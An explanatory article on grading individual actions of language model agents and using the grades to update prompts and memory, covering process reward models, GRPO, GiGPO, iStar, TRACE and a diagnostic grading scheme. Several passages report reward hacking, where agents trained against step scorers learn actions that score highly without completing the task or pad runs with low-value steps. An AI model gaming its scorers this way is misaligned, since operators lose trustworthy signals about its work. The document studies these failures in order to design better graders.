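# Grading the individual actions of language model agents and using the grades to update their prompts and memory during deployment

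## Agents, trajectories and the problem of crediting single actions

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. A language model agent uses such a model to act over several steps. The model picks an action, such as sending a message or calling another program, known as a tool. The environment returns a result, and the model uses that result to pick its next action.

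Operators of a deployed agent want it to learn from the tasks it has finished. One way is to grade every action in a finished task and use the grades to update the agent's prompt and memory, leaving the model itself unchanged. This requires distinguishing the actions that helped from those that did not.

A customer might tell an online shop's support agent that a lamp arrived broken. The agent asks for the order number, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, issues the refund and confirms it to the customer. *EvoClinician* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for medical diagnosis, but names customer service as a domain with the same structure. There, the agent must choose among clarifying questions, policy lookups, account actions and escalation, and must weigh the quality of the resolution against the time it takes.

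Before each action, the model receives a block of text. It begins with the prompt, which holds instructions that are the same for every customer, such as the tone to use and the size of refund the agent may approve. The conversation so far follows. The text may also include a few notes from an external memory, a store outside the model that keeps records of earlier tasks. A search step picks the notes that most resemble the present situation. The agent's conversations during deployment do not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so without an external memory or an edited prompt, the agent handles each complaint about a broken lamp with no information from earlier ones.

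A trajectory is the full record of one task. It is a list of triples (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁), where hₜ is the history the agent has before action t, aₜ is the action, and oₜ₊₁ is the observation the environment returns. For the agent's third action in the lamp case, h₃ contains the complaint, the order number and the order record, a₃ is the policy lookup, and o₄ is the text of the policy. The history rarely includes every relevant fact. For example, if the customer dropped the lamp, h₃ would not show it.

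An outcome score, written S, is one number or verdict on the whole finished task. The shop might give 90 out of 100 when the refund arrives and the customer does not write again.

### Crediting one action

That 90 applies to all five actions together. Credit assignment means working out how much each one contributed. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions".

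A small example from Pignatelli and colleagues shows why success alone is a poor guide to which actions helped. An agent chooses between two actions at every step, but the first choice alone determines whether the run ends with a reward of 1 or 0. After a good first choice, every later action counts as optimal because the run will succeed whatever the agent does, yet none of those actions contributed to the success. The closing message in the lamp case may be similar, appearing in every successful run without being needed for success. A careless action can also succeed by luck. An agent that pays out without checking the order will often be dealing with a customer who has a valid claim, and the run will score well.

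The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys credit assignment research up to July 2026 and reports that agent tasks take from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). If the only feedback is a final score, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

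### Value and advantage

To make "contributed" exact, He and colleagues start from an objective for the whole task. Every action has a cost c(aₜ), which may stand for money, time or computing power, and C is the sum of these costs over the trajectory. The objective is the final score minus the weighted cost:

J = S − λC

The weight λ (lambda) is zero or more and sets how many points of score one unit of cost is worth. When λ = 0, cost has no effect.

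The state value V is the J that the agent can expect, on average, from a given history onwards if it goes on acting as it usually does. The action value Q is the same average, restricted to the cases in which the agent takes one particular action next. The advantage A is the difference between them, and so measures how much better an action is than the agent's average choice in the same situation:

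V(hₜ) = E[J | hₜ]

Q(hₜ, aₜ) = E[J | hₜ, aₜ]

A(hₜ, aₜ) = Q(hₜ, aₜ) − V(hₜ)

E is the average over all the ways the task might go, and the bar means "given". Costs from earlier actions are included in both Q and V, so they cancel in the subtraction.

Suppose the customer has reported the broken lamp and supplied the order number. With invented figures and λ = 0.5, the agent's options might look like this:

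| Next action | How often the agent takes it | Average S | Average C | Q | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 50% | 90 | 20 | 80 | +12 |
| Refund at once | 30% | 55 | 10 | 50 | −18 |
| Pass the case to a human | 20% | 95 | 60 | 65 | −3 |

The state value is the average of the Q column, weighted by how often the agent takes each action: 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 65 = 68. Subtracting 68 from each Q gives the last column.

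Handing the case to a human produces the best score but has a negative advantage because human time is expensive. If the shop ignored cost by setting λ to zero, V would be 80.5 and the advantage of a handover would become +14.5. The choice of λ therefore determines whether the agent should learn to seek help or avoid it, and the operator cannot work out the right value from the transcripts.

The figures in the table are averages, so a single run can be misleading. A run with an immediate refund may end with a J of 90, even though the refund's advantage is −18. Advantage also depends on how the agent currently behaves. Once the agent always looks up the order first, V rises to 80 and the advantage of the lookup falls to zero, although the lookup is as useful as before. A grade that reflects advantage can therefore go out of date when the agent improves.

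Nobody has the table for a working agent. The direct way to fill it in would be to return to the same moment many times, try each action, let the task continue, and compare the results. Zhang shows that this comparison gives an unbiased estimate if both branches restart from the same state, including the parts that the text does not record, and continue under the same conditions. Restoring that state is difficult when, for example, a payment system has already sent the money.

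Judging the action from the transcript takes fewer resources, but Zhang proves a limit on what it can show. In the shop example, the log might contain cases that look identical up to the decision. The agent refunded half of the customers and sent the other half a replacement, based on something missing from the log, and everyone ended up satisfied. Perhaps the refunded customers would have rejected a replacement, while the others would have accepted either remedy. Refunds are then better on average. Or perhaps the refunded customers would have accepted either, while the others would have rejected a refund, which makes replacements better. Both possibilities produce the same log, so no method that reads only the log can determine even whether a refund has a positive or negative effect.

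A step grader, a model or rule that judges each action in a trajectory, therefore estimates advantage. He et al. acknowledge that their own grader's labels are estimates, and they use them as a learning signal without claiming they are ground truth.

### What can change after deployment

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent system into four parts that experience could alter: the model's weights, the context (the prompt and memory), the tools, and the architecture, which determines which model or component acts when. It describes self-evolution as a function that takes the current system, a trajectory and some feedback, and returns a new system for the next task. The change has to persist, so an agent that follows a customer's correction only for the rest of one conversation has not evolved in this sense.

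Changing the weights requires further training, with access to the weights and a lot of computation. Adding tools requires writing and testing new software. The prompt and memory are plain text, which suits them to step grades because a grader can write down the reason for each grade, and that reason can go almost directly into an instruction or a note. The edit takes effect on the next task. In one set of runs by He and colleagues, grading and updating together took about six seconds per case. An operator can also read and delete a single rule, which isn't possible with a change to the weights.

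He and colleagues use the term test-time learning for any method that updates an agent's internal state during deployment, using only information gained during that deployment. The model's weights stay fixed in their experiments, as they do in the general approach of updating prompts and memory.

Prompt and memory serve somewhat different purposes, though the model reads both as text. Gao and colleagues associate the prompt with how to phrase instructions, and memory with what to store, forget and retrieve. A prompt rule is a short standing instruction that the model reads in every task, such as "Look up the order before issuing any refund." A memory entry is a stored record of one situation with its action, result and grade, and the model reads it only when a similar situation comes up. Memory is therefore the better place to note that one brand of lamp ships with its bulb in a separate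 box, and that customers who report the lamp dead have often not found the bulb.

The process is a loop. The agent works through a task with its current prompt and the memory entries the search returns. When the task ends, the operator's scoring method supplies S and the cost records supply C. The step grader reads the trajectory and both numbers, then gives each action a step grade, usually a label with a short reason. An updater then uses the step grades to edit the prompt and memory. It might add the rule about looking up orders and store the premature refund as a memory entry with a warning label. The edited agent serves the next customer, and the grader grades that trajectory too.

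### How the loop came about

Two lines of earlier research led to this loop. One concerned mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared models that learned from final answers with models that learned from the individual steps of a solution. On grade-school word problems, the two kinds of model had similar rates of wrong answers, but their reasoning differed much more. Of the problems it answered correctly, the best model that learned only from final answers made at least one faulty step in 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the best model with step-level feedback.

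*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more feedback. Human labellers marked about 800,000 solution steps as positive, negative or neutral. A process reward model, which outputs a score for each step, was trained on these labels and then picked the most promising solution from a large set of candidates. Its picks were correct on 78.2% of the test problems, clearly better than those of a model trained on final results. To explain the difference, Lightman and colleagues point to the extra information in step labels, which show where a mistake is, not just that the final answer is wrong.

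The idea has to be adapted for agents. A line of algebra can be judged right or wrong on its own, but it is harder to judge whether an agent was right to ask a customer for a photograph. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that step-level reward models for agents have to estimate the correctness of an action from the eventual outcome.

The other line of research dealt with agents from the start. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) let an agent attempt a task, scored the attempt, and had a language model write a short reflection on what went wrong. The agent then tried again with the reflection in its memory, which held at most a few reflections, and with its weights unchanged. In a text simulation of household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, with up to 12 attempts per task. The method is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*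 (2026) describes a version that scores after each action and keeps at most three reflections.

The original Reflexion gave each attempt a single score, so the model that wrote the reflection had to work out for itself which action caused a failure. Shinn and colleagues named this credit assignment problem as a main difficulty, and acknowledged that the method depends on the model's ability to evaluate itself and has no formal guarantee. Their agent could also use its notes more easily than the support agent can, because it retried the same task after each failure. A note that the spatula is in the second drawer helps a lot on the next attempt in the same kitchen but very little in a different one.

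These lines of research came together in agents that grade their own steps, such as EvoClinician. EvoClinician, by He and colleagues, takes the idea of denser feedback from work on mathematical reasoning, and argues that reflection methods often fail to credit single actions in long tasks where actions have costs. The agent questions a simulated patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. A Process Grader then labels every action for usefulness and cost, and an Evolver turns the labels into prompt rules and memory entries. Each case appears only once, so a lesson is useful only if it helps with a different patient.

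The grader's work is easier in the experiment than it would be in a shop, because the score S comes from a judge model that has access to the recorded diagnosis. Customer complaints have no recorded right answer, so the shop has to construct S from weaker signs, such as a reopened ticket or a poor rating. The grader reads S before it labels any action, so errors in S can affect the grades of individual actions.

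## Choosing the feedback: one final score or a score for every action

The least detailed feedback an operator can pass to the updater is the outcome score S alone. A written critique of the whole trajectory adds reasons. A step grade for each action adds a judgement on every decision, including those a critic might have passed over. The extra detail makes it easier to edit the prompt. It can also make the feedback more subjective, because S may come from a payment record, while a step grade often reflects a model's view of what a good action looks like.

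### One score for the whole run

Suppose the support agent handles another broken lamp in eight actions. It asks for the order number, looks up the order, asks for a photograph and reads the refund policy. It then overwrites the delivery address on the customer's account with an old one from the order record. Finally, it issues the refund, confirms it and closes the ticket. The fifth action is harmful because the customer's next parcel will go to her old flat. But the refund arrives, she rates the conversation highly, and S is 90.

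Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models by trial and error, shows in numbers what follows from using S alone. It samples several runs of the same task and gives run i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Sᵢ − mean of S) / (standard deviation of S)

If four runs score 90, 90, 50 and 50, the mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 20, so a run that scored 90 gets an advantage of +1. The usual version for agents, which *TAPO* (2026) sets out, gives every action its run's advantage. All eight actions get +1, so training makes the address change more likely along with the order lookup. An updater that doesn't change the weights makes the same mistake if it saves the whole transcript as an example of good service.

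Agents that get a single score for the whole run can also learn useless habits. Zhang describes an "echo trap", in which such agents settled into calling the same tool repeatedly with the same parameters.

More runs of the same task can help. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO already gives credit to parts of a run whenever several runs begin identically. In effect, the shared opening receives the average score of all the runs that start with it. Suppose six runs average 70, and three of them share their first four actions and end with 90, 50 and 50. The shared opening receives about 63, which is below average, so those four actions lose credit overall even though one of the runs did well. They found that such overlaps were frequent when training models on mathematics problems.

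A shop rarely gets six attempts at the same customer. Even if it did, averaging S over those attempts would reduce the effect of luck but would not reveal the harm from the address change, because S does not record it.

### A written critique of the run

The reflections in Reflexion are critiques of this kind. For the eight-action run, the model might write that the agent was polite and quick but should have asked for the photograph in its first message. An updater can turn that critique into a prompt rule with almost no work.

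The critique may never mention the address, because the request doesn't require the model to consider the fifth action and a score of 90 gives it little reason to look for errors. Asking for a grade on each action requires the model to assess the fifth one, though the grade may still be wrong. The two forms are also easy to combine. The grader that He and colleagues use labels every action, then briefly summarizes why the run earned its score and which earlier steps helped or harmed it.

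### A judge that reads the finished run

A prompted judge, such as the grader in EvoClinician, is the simplest source of step grades. The operator writes grading instructions for a capable language model, which applies them to the transcript when a task ends. The judge needs no training, and the operator does not have to rerun the environment.

A judge that reads the run afterwards can see what each action brought back, but hindsight can also bias its scores. Zhang warns that knowing the outcome does not separate luck from contribution, and treats a judge's scores as proxies for causal credit until someone has checked them against real reruns. A model that grades its own actions may also overrate them.

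*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how a scorer's assumptions can fail in a new field. It applied three step scorers from general reasoning to agents that analyse data by writing code. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone on a map. The code ran without an error message but the zone was missing from the image, yet the scorer marked the step correct. The scorers also penalised useful exploration. If an agent guessed a column name and got an error, they treated the step as a failure, even though the agent had learned something about the file. When the scorers picked the best of up to 16 attempts, the results were no better than a majority vote, which needs no scorer.

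Qiu and colleagues responded by training a scorer that can run its own checks in the environment and has a separate neutral score for exploratory steps. Selecting attempts with it raised the agents' results by 11.28% on DABStep, a data analysis benchmark. A shop could let its own judge run checks, without any training, by giving it read access to the account database. The judge might then detect that the address on file no longer matches the one the customer gave.

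### Running the task again from each action

The direct way to measure an action's value is to rerun the task many times from just before the action and many times from just after it. The share of runs that succeed from just after the action estimates Q, and the share from just before it estimates V. These estimates involve no judgment beyond what went into S.

Precision is expensive. For n independent runs with a true success rate of p, the 95% margin of error e is approximately

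e = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Rearranging for n, with p = 0.5 and e = 0.1, gives

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

Estimating Q to within 0.1 for every action in a ten-step trajectory takes about 960 further runs. Halving the margin to 0.05 takes four times as many. The advantage, which is the difference between Q and V, needs more runs than Q alone because the errors in the two estimates combine. Estimating it to within 0.1 takes about 192 runs from the point before the action and another 192 from the point after it.

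These figures become impractically large for long tasks. In the software engineering set-up that Zhang cites, 96 continuations for each of about 64 turns would take about 6,100 runs. If the average continuation is half as long as a full run, grading one trajectory would take roughly 400 million tokens.

Researchers usually accept rougher labels. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao et al., 2025) describes a shortcut in which an action gets a 1 if any of its continuations succeeds, and a 0 otherwise. If the agent fails four times in five after an action, that action still has an 83% chance of getting a 1 when eight continuations are run (1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83).

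Even a precise estimate does not measure whether the action was right. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a continuation score depends on what the agent does next, so an agent's mistakes will get high scores if it recovers well from them. The paper instead treats a chain of reasoning as correct only if every step is correct. It trains a scorer on this rule and tests the idea on mathematics. The rule suits agents less well, because an agent that clicks the wrong link can often press the back button and lose almost nothing.

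A deployed agent cannot use continuations when its actions are irreversible. The shop cannot take back a refund and issue it 95 more times, and a customer who has heard an offer cannot hear it as new again. Even a separate test copy has problems. Zhang notes that a reset can take seconds to minutes, that web pages change between visits, and that a training run may send real requests or alter real files. An operator could run the continuations in a simulated shop with simulated customers, but the results would describe those customers rather than real ones.

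### Comparing actions taken from identical states

Comparing actions takes less computation when it reuses existing runs. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduces GiGPO, which collects several runs of one task, searches them for identical states, and compares the actions taken from each shared state. The paper's example is WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a product that fits an instruction. Several runs reach the same page of search results. One opens the first item, another opens the second, and another moves to the next page. Based on the runs' later results, GiGPO ranks these actions in that order, from best to worst.

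The final advantage of an action has two parts:

A = A(run) + ω × A(step)

A(run) is the whole-run advantage from GRPO, A(step) comes from the comparison at the shared state, and ω is the weight on A(step). *State2State* (2026) notes that the method requires no extra runs from each state.

In a simplified version for the shop, five runs of the same test case reach the point where the customer has given her order number. Three look up the order, and each scores 1. Two refund immediately, and one scores 1 and the other 0. The average is 0.8, so each lookup gets +0.2. The two immediate refunds get +0.2 and −0.8, an average of −0.3. The lucky refund still gets credit, but lookups do better on average.

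GiGPO works well where states recur. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with GiGPO. In ALFWorld, the household simulation from the Reflexion experiments, GRPO reached 66.3% success and GiGPO reached 86.3%. In WebShop, the figures were 59.1% and 66.1%.

Open-ended tasks are harder for GiGPO because two runs seldom produce the same text. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to answer difficult research questions from a large collection of documents. Its version of GiGPO scored 27.7 on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, slightly below the 30.0 of plain GRPO. A customer service log would have the same problem. The operator could match cases loosely, for example by grouping all complaints about broken lamps where the order number is known, but this brings back hidden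 differences between customers. Exact matching can hide differences too, because the grouping, as *TAPO* describes it, relies on identical observations, and two agents looking at the same page may have done different things to get there.

### Training a model to score steps

A process reward model predicts an action's score instead of estimating it from repeated runs. Training the model takes many runs, but it can then score a new action in a single pass.

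*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) introduces AgentPRM, which trains a process reward model in a repeating cycle. The agent first completes 10,000 runs in ALFWorld. Where several runs contain the same action from the same state, AgentPRM averages their eventual rewards to estimate Q. A 3-billion-parameter model then learns to predict this estimate from the history and the action. Finally, the agent learns to choose actions that the model scores highly, while staying close to its previous behaviour. Three cycles raised success on unfamiliar games from 64.9% to 88.1%.

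The scorer can also help an agent whose weights stay fixed. At each turn the agent proposes 16 possible responses, the scorer ranks them, and the agent carries out only the top-ranked one. This raised the final agent from 88.1% to 91.0%, and the agent from the end of the first cycle from 73.9% to 84.3%. The starting agent gained only three points. The method suits live use because no actions have to be undone, although the agent has to generate 16 proposals for each action it carries out.

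Choudhury also found that training an agent against such a scorer for too long can make it worse at the task. In one test, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps while the process reward kept rising, because the agent had learned to produce actions that the scorer rated highly but that did not complete the task. Choudhury tried to detect this with several scorers trained on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose together, so they gave no warning.

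Xi and colleagues also call their system AgentPRM, but they ask what a step score should measure. Their answer has two parts. Promise is the chance of eventual success after the action, which is Q. Progress is the change in that chance since the previous action:

progress = Q(hₜ, aₜ) − Q(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Suppose a web agent has to post a comment, and its predicted chance of success is 0.40. It logs in, which raises the chance to 0.55, then reloads the page, which changes nothing, then fills in the wrong form, which lowers the chance to 0.35. The login and the reload both have a promise of 0.55, so grading by promise alone would give them equal credit. Their progress is +0.15 for the login and 0 for the reload, while the wrong form has a progress of −0.20.

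Progress equals advantage only if the environment responds predictably. Xi and colleagues assume it does, but customers are unpredictable. If a customer answers a sensible question with an angry threat to cancel, the predicted chance of success falls, and the question gets a low score because of her reply.

Xi and colleagues train their scorer on single runs to avoid generating repeated continuations. The target for each action combines the scorer's own predictions for the following steps with the real result at the end, which is called temporal-difference learning. They tested the scorer with a search that keeps eight partial runs and tries eight actions from each. On WebShop, with a 3-billion-parameter agent, the search succeeded 76.0% of the time, compared with 57.0% using a scorer trained on final outcomes and 54.5% using one that measured promise alone.

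That search needs to try different actions from the same point, which is possible on a simulated shopping site but not with a real customer. Choudhury calls this kind of search impractical for agents in uncertain environments. A live shop could copy only the part of this work that ranks proposals before acting.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, do without a numerical target for each step. Their method, iStar, takes pairs of whole runs in which one did better than the other. It trains a copy of the language model to favour the better run of each pair. The score of a single action then comes from comparing the trained copy with the agent as it was before:

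r = β × log(probability under the trained copy / probability under the earlier agent)

Here β is a scaling factor. If the copy gives an action a probability of 0.30 and the earlier agent gave it 0.15, the ratio is 2 and the reward is β ln 2, or about 0.69β. An action whose probability halves gets about −0.69β. No one labels individual steps, and the step rewards add up to the score used to compare whole runs.

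On WebShop, with a 7-billion-parameter model, iStar reached 86.5% success, against 80.1% for GRPO and 84.1% for GiGPO. Its lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between training runs. The results on SOTOPIA, a simulation of social conversations in which each speaker has private goals, are more relevant to customer service. A language model judges how far a speaker achieved its goal, because this can't be checked against a fact. iStar raised goal completion by up to 14% when the agent talked to a copy of itself and by up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o.

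Continuations, GiGPO, both versions of AgentPRM and iStar all compute their step scores from the outcome. They can divide S more accurately among the eight actions, but if the harm from the overwritten address never affects S, their step scores won't reflect it either.

### Measuring how much closer the answer has come

For research tasks with a known answer, TRACE, a method by Tao and colleagues, uses a fixed language model to calculate the probability of the correct answer given the transcript so far. It recalculates this probability after each tool call and gives credit to calls that raise it, even if the run eventually fails.

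Let dₖ be the remaining gap after k calls, defined as the average negative log-probability of the words in the correct answer, plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is

δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

Suppose the gap starts at 4. A search returns a list of links and leaves the gap at 4. Opening a document cuts it to 2, a repeated search leaves it at 2, and opening a second document cuts it to 0.5. The four actions earn credits of 0, 0.69, 0 and 1.39. Their sum is log(4 / 0.5) = 2.08, which depends only on the first and last gap, so an agent cannot raise its total credit by adding pointless calls.

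The first search gets no credit, although the agent needed it to find the document. TRACE therefore averages each call's credit with those of the next two calls, giving later calls less weight. With the weights that Tao and colleagues use, the first search gets 0.23. But the repeated search gets 0.62, only because a useful call follows it. These figures leave out a term that TRACE adds for the final result near the end of a run.

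A 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2 on BrowseComp-Plus before training, 30.0 after training with GRPO and 35.6 with TRACE. TRACE's score dropped to 31.1 when Tao and colleagues gave the step credit too much weight. It dropped to 28.9, below the 30.0 that GRPO reached without step credit, when they looked too many calls ahead. They trained the model only once per setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

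TRACE needs a short correct answer and a model whose output probabilities the operator can read. A complaint about a lamp has no short correct answer, but a diagnostic agent's case might have one once a later test has confirmed the disease.

### Decision models used as they come

In November 2026 Fan and colleagues showed that a step scorer for agents may need no special training. A decision model is a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. They used a commercial one, Jev 1.13, exactly as its maker supplies it. The model receives the task and a log of the run, then answers one question per step: did this step make progress toward completing the task? The credit for a step is

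c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

Here p is the answer for that step, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the answers for all steps in eight runs of the same task. If μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, a step with p = 0.8 gets a credit of +1.5. Training then multiplies this credit by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary whole-run advantage.

Adding the credit to GRPO raised success from 66.3% to 90.0% in ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 72.2% in WebShop. Much of the benefit came early. In the first round of training, all eight runs failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks, and GRPO learns nothing about a task when every run gets the same score. The decision model could still distinguish an agent that opened the fridge and took the potato from one that stood still. Scoring 128 runs took about ten seconds and cost about $0.12.

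Such scores can discourage an action the agent needs. In WebShop, an untrained agent often buys the wrong product, so buying scored low on average and searching scored high. Credit calculated with the formula above taught the agent to browse more and buy less, even though it can only succeed by buying. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same type, such as one purchase with another. An updater that writes prompt rules could make the same mistake. If an agent often issues refunds badly, the updater could turn low grades for refunds into a rule against refunds, when the useful rule would describe which refunds to issue.

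They also tried replacing the decision model with a simple rule that gave a step 1 point unless it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result. The agent then looked around and checked its inventory more often, which earned points without advancing the task. Partway through training, the success rate was 11.4% with the rule, 37.1% with GRPO without any step credit, and 72.1% with the decision model.

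The log shows the decision model whether the run succeeded, so its scores are not independent of the outcome. But they do not simply repeat the outcome, since an action without effect scored the same in won and lost runs. The larger limits are that Fan and colleagues tested one small agent in two simulated environments and used the scores only to train weights. The decision model also gives a probability without a reason, so the updater has to work out what the rule should be. And when asked about progress, the decision model may give the address change a low score without marking it as harmful.

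### Results against opinions

Outcome scores are harder to dispute because they depend on facts such as whether the refund arrived, which the agent cannot change by making its actions look sensible. They also leave the agent free to find unusual methods. If it discovers that many "broken" lamps only have a loose bulb, it may start by asking customers to tighten the bulb. A judge that expects an order lookup first might mark this request as a delay, while S would show that customers were satisfied sooner. The scorers that penalised exploration in the tests by Qiu and colleagues made this kind of mistake.

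The agent is also free to use methods the shop would not accept, such as skipping checks that rarely matter. S deserves this trust only when it is based on reliable evidence. A score built from customer ratings is also an opinion, though it comes from the person the agent was meant to help.

The case for step scores is strongest when outcomes are rare, the same across runs, or slow to arrive. GiGPO, iStar, TRACE and the decision-model method all combined step scores with the outcome, and all improved on whole-run credit in at least some tasks. TRACE's results got worse when step credit had too much weight, which supports keeping the outcome in the calculation.

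Those gains came from changing weights, and they do not transfer directly to an agent that edits its prompt. Fan and colleagues trained each agent on 19,200 runs, so one mistaken step score had little influence. A prompt updater may write a rule after a single case. With no other runs to compare, it needs step grades more, but it is also less protected from a wrong grade. It is sensible to use step grades to propose changes and outcomes on later tasks to decide whether to keep them, after separately testing the judge's accuracy.

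The table compares the sources for an operator who cannot or will not change the agent's weights. Experiments support the listed uses of critiques, prompted judges and trained process reward models. The listed uses of the other sources of step scores are inferences from how the methods work.

| Source | What it needs | What it costs | Use with the agent's weights fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome score | A way to score the finished task | Little beyond the scoring itself | Compare whole prompts over many tasks |
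| Written critique | A capable model, the transcript and S | One model call per task | Add general advice to the prompt or memory |
| Prompted judge | The same, plus grading instructions | One longer model call per task | Write prompt rules and memory entries, with reasons |
| Repeated continuations | An environment that can return to any step | About 96 runs per step for a margin of 0.1 | Check a judge's grades in a simulator |
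| Identical states (GiGPO) | Several runs that pass through the same state | No runs beyond those already collected | Compare options in a test environment and write a rule for the better one |
| Trained process reward model | Thousands of scored runs and the means to train a model | 10,000 runs per cycle in Choudhury's version, then one pass per action | Rank proposed actions before the agent carries one out |
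| Implicit step rewards (iStar) | Pairs of better and worse runs, and access to model probabilities | Training a second language model | Pick out actions in stored runs for memory |
| Answer probability (TRACE) | A short correct answer and access to model probabilities | One scoring pass per run | Find the tool calls that gathered useful evidence |
| Decision model | A question, a log of the run and access to the service | About $0.12 per 128 runs | Flag weak steps for a fuller review |

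## Writing a grading scheme for usefulness and efficiency

An operator who picks a prompted judge has to tell it what a good action is. EvoClinician's Process Grader is a good starting example because He and colleagues published both its prompt and a theory of what its labels should mean. The two differ in places, and anyone who adapts the scheme to another job has to decide how to handle each difference.

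### The grader's instructions

After each case, the grader receives the transcript, the submitted diagnosis, the final score S and the cost of each action, but not the patient's hidden file.

The grader judges whether each action reduced uncertainty about the diagnosis, given what the agent knew at the time (yield), and whether similar information could have come at a lower cost or in fewer steps (efficiency). It then picks one of four labels (HIGH_YIELD, LOW_YIELD, INEFFICIENT or CRITICAL_ERROR) and writes a reason of one to three sentences. A question that separates two likely diagnoses has a high yield. An expensive confirmatory test before any basic screening is inefficient, even if the result helps. When He and colleagues dropped the efficiency criterion, the diagnoses were nearly as good but the average case cost 18% more.

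Neither question covers safety. The prompt lists CRITICAL_ERROR without defining it. The label is for actions that increase risk or block the correct diagnosis, but that definition appears only in the theory, so a grader that has only the prompt must infer the meaning from the name.

The first question also fits only actions that gather information. In the broken-lamp case, the agent learns nothing new from issuing the refund, so a grader who reads the question strictly would give a low yield to the one action the customer wanted. The theory also counts actions that improve the correctness of the result. A shop could instead ask, "Did this action establish something the agent needed to know, or bring the case closer to a resolution that our policy allows?"

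### From estimates to labels

He and colleagues describe a simple rule that could produce the labels. It uses the estimated value of an action, v, and its estimated efficiency, η (eta), which is value relative to cost. The designer sets two thresholds for value, α₁ and a lower one α₀, and one for efficiency, β. The first line that fits gives the label:

1. CRITICAL_ERROR if the action increases risk or blocks the correct diagnosis
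2. HIGH_YIELD if v ≥ α₁ and η ≥ β
3. INEFFICIENT if v ≥ α₀ and η < β
4. LOW_YIELD otherwise

Information gain is one way to put a number on v. Let b be the agent's belief, a probability for each possible diagnosis d. Shannon entropy measures the uncertainty in that belief, here in bits:

H(b) = −Σ b(d) log₂ b(d)

An even choice between two diagnoses carries 1 bit, and certainty carries 0. The information gain of action t is the drop in entropy, and its efficiency is the gain per unit of cost:

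IGₜ = H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁)

ηₜ = IGₜ / (c(aₜ) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose an agent gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Asking a question that costs 10 units changes the probabilities to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. This lowers the entropy to about 0.92 bits, a gain of about 0.58 bits. A head scan would identify the diagnosis with certainty and gain the full 1.5 bits, but it costs 1,200 units in He and colleagues' sample cost table.

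The table sets α₁ at 0.5 bits, α₀ at 0.1 bits and β at 0.01 bits per unit, and adds two invented actions for comparison.

| Action | Cost | Gain (bits) | Gain per unit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted question | 10 | 0.58 | 0.058 | HIGH_YIELD |
| Scan that settles the matter | 1,200 | 1.5 | 0.00125 | INEFFICIENT |
| Vague question | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | LOW_YIELD |
| Scan with an unclear result | 1,200 | 0.05 | 0.00004 | LOW_YIELD |

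The last row is awkward because the unclear scan was the least efficient of the four but falls below α₀, so it isn't labeled INEFFICIENT.

A fixed β causes a bigger problem, because it can keep any realistic head scan from being graded HIGH_YIELD. With a threshold of 0.01 bits per unit of cost, a scan costing 1,200 would have to gain 12 bits, which is the uncertainty in a choice among 4,096 equally likely diagnoses. The question in the prompt is more sensible because it compares the action with cheaper ways to learn the same thing. If there are none, the scan can be the right choice, and the grader did give a head scan HIGH_YIELD in a sample transcript from He and colleagues.

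The threshold can also conflict with the objective J = S − λC. Suppose the agent has asked the question and now gives its leading diagnosis a probability of 0.8. If a correct diagnosis scores 100 and a wrong one 0, submitting now scores 80 on average. A scan would add 20 points and cost 1,200 units, so it raises J whenever λ is below 20 / 1,200, or about 0.017. At λ = 0.01 the scan raises J by 8 points, yet the rule still labels it INEFFICIENT. An updater that relied on this label would teach the agent to skip a test that improves the operator's objective.

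### When a good finding increases uncertainty

Entropy measures how spread out a belief is, regardless of whether the belief is right. Suppose the agent gives migraine a probability of 0.9 and a brain tumour 0.1, and the patient has a tumour. An examination finding then moves the belief to 0.5 and 0.5. Entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1, so the realised gain is −0.53 bits and the rule grades the finding LOW_YIELD, even though it moved the belief towards the correct diagnosis. The rule can also make the opposite error, since a misleading result that moves an even belief to 0.95 for the wrong disease gains 0.71 bits.

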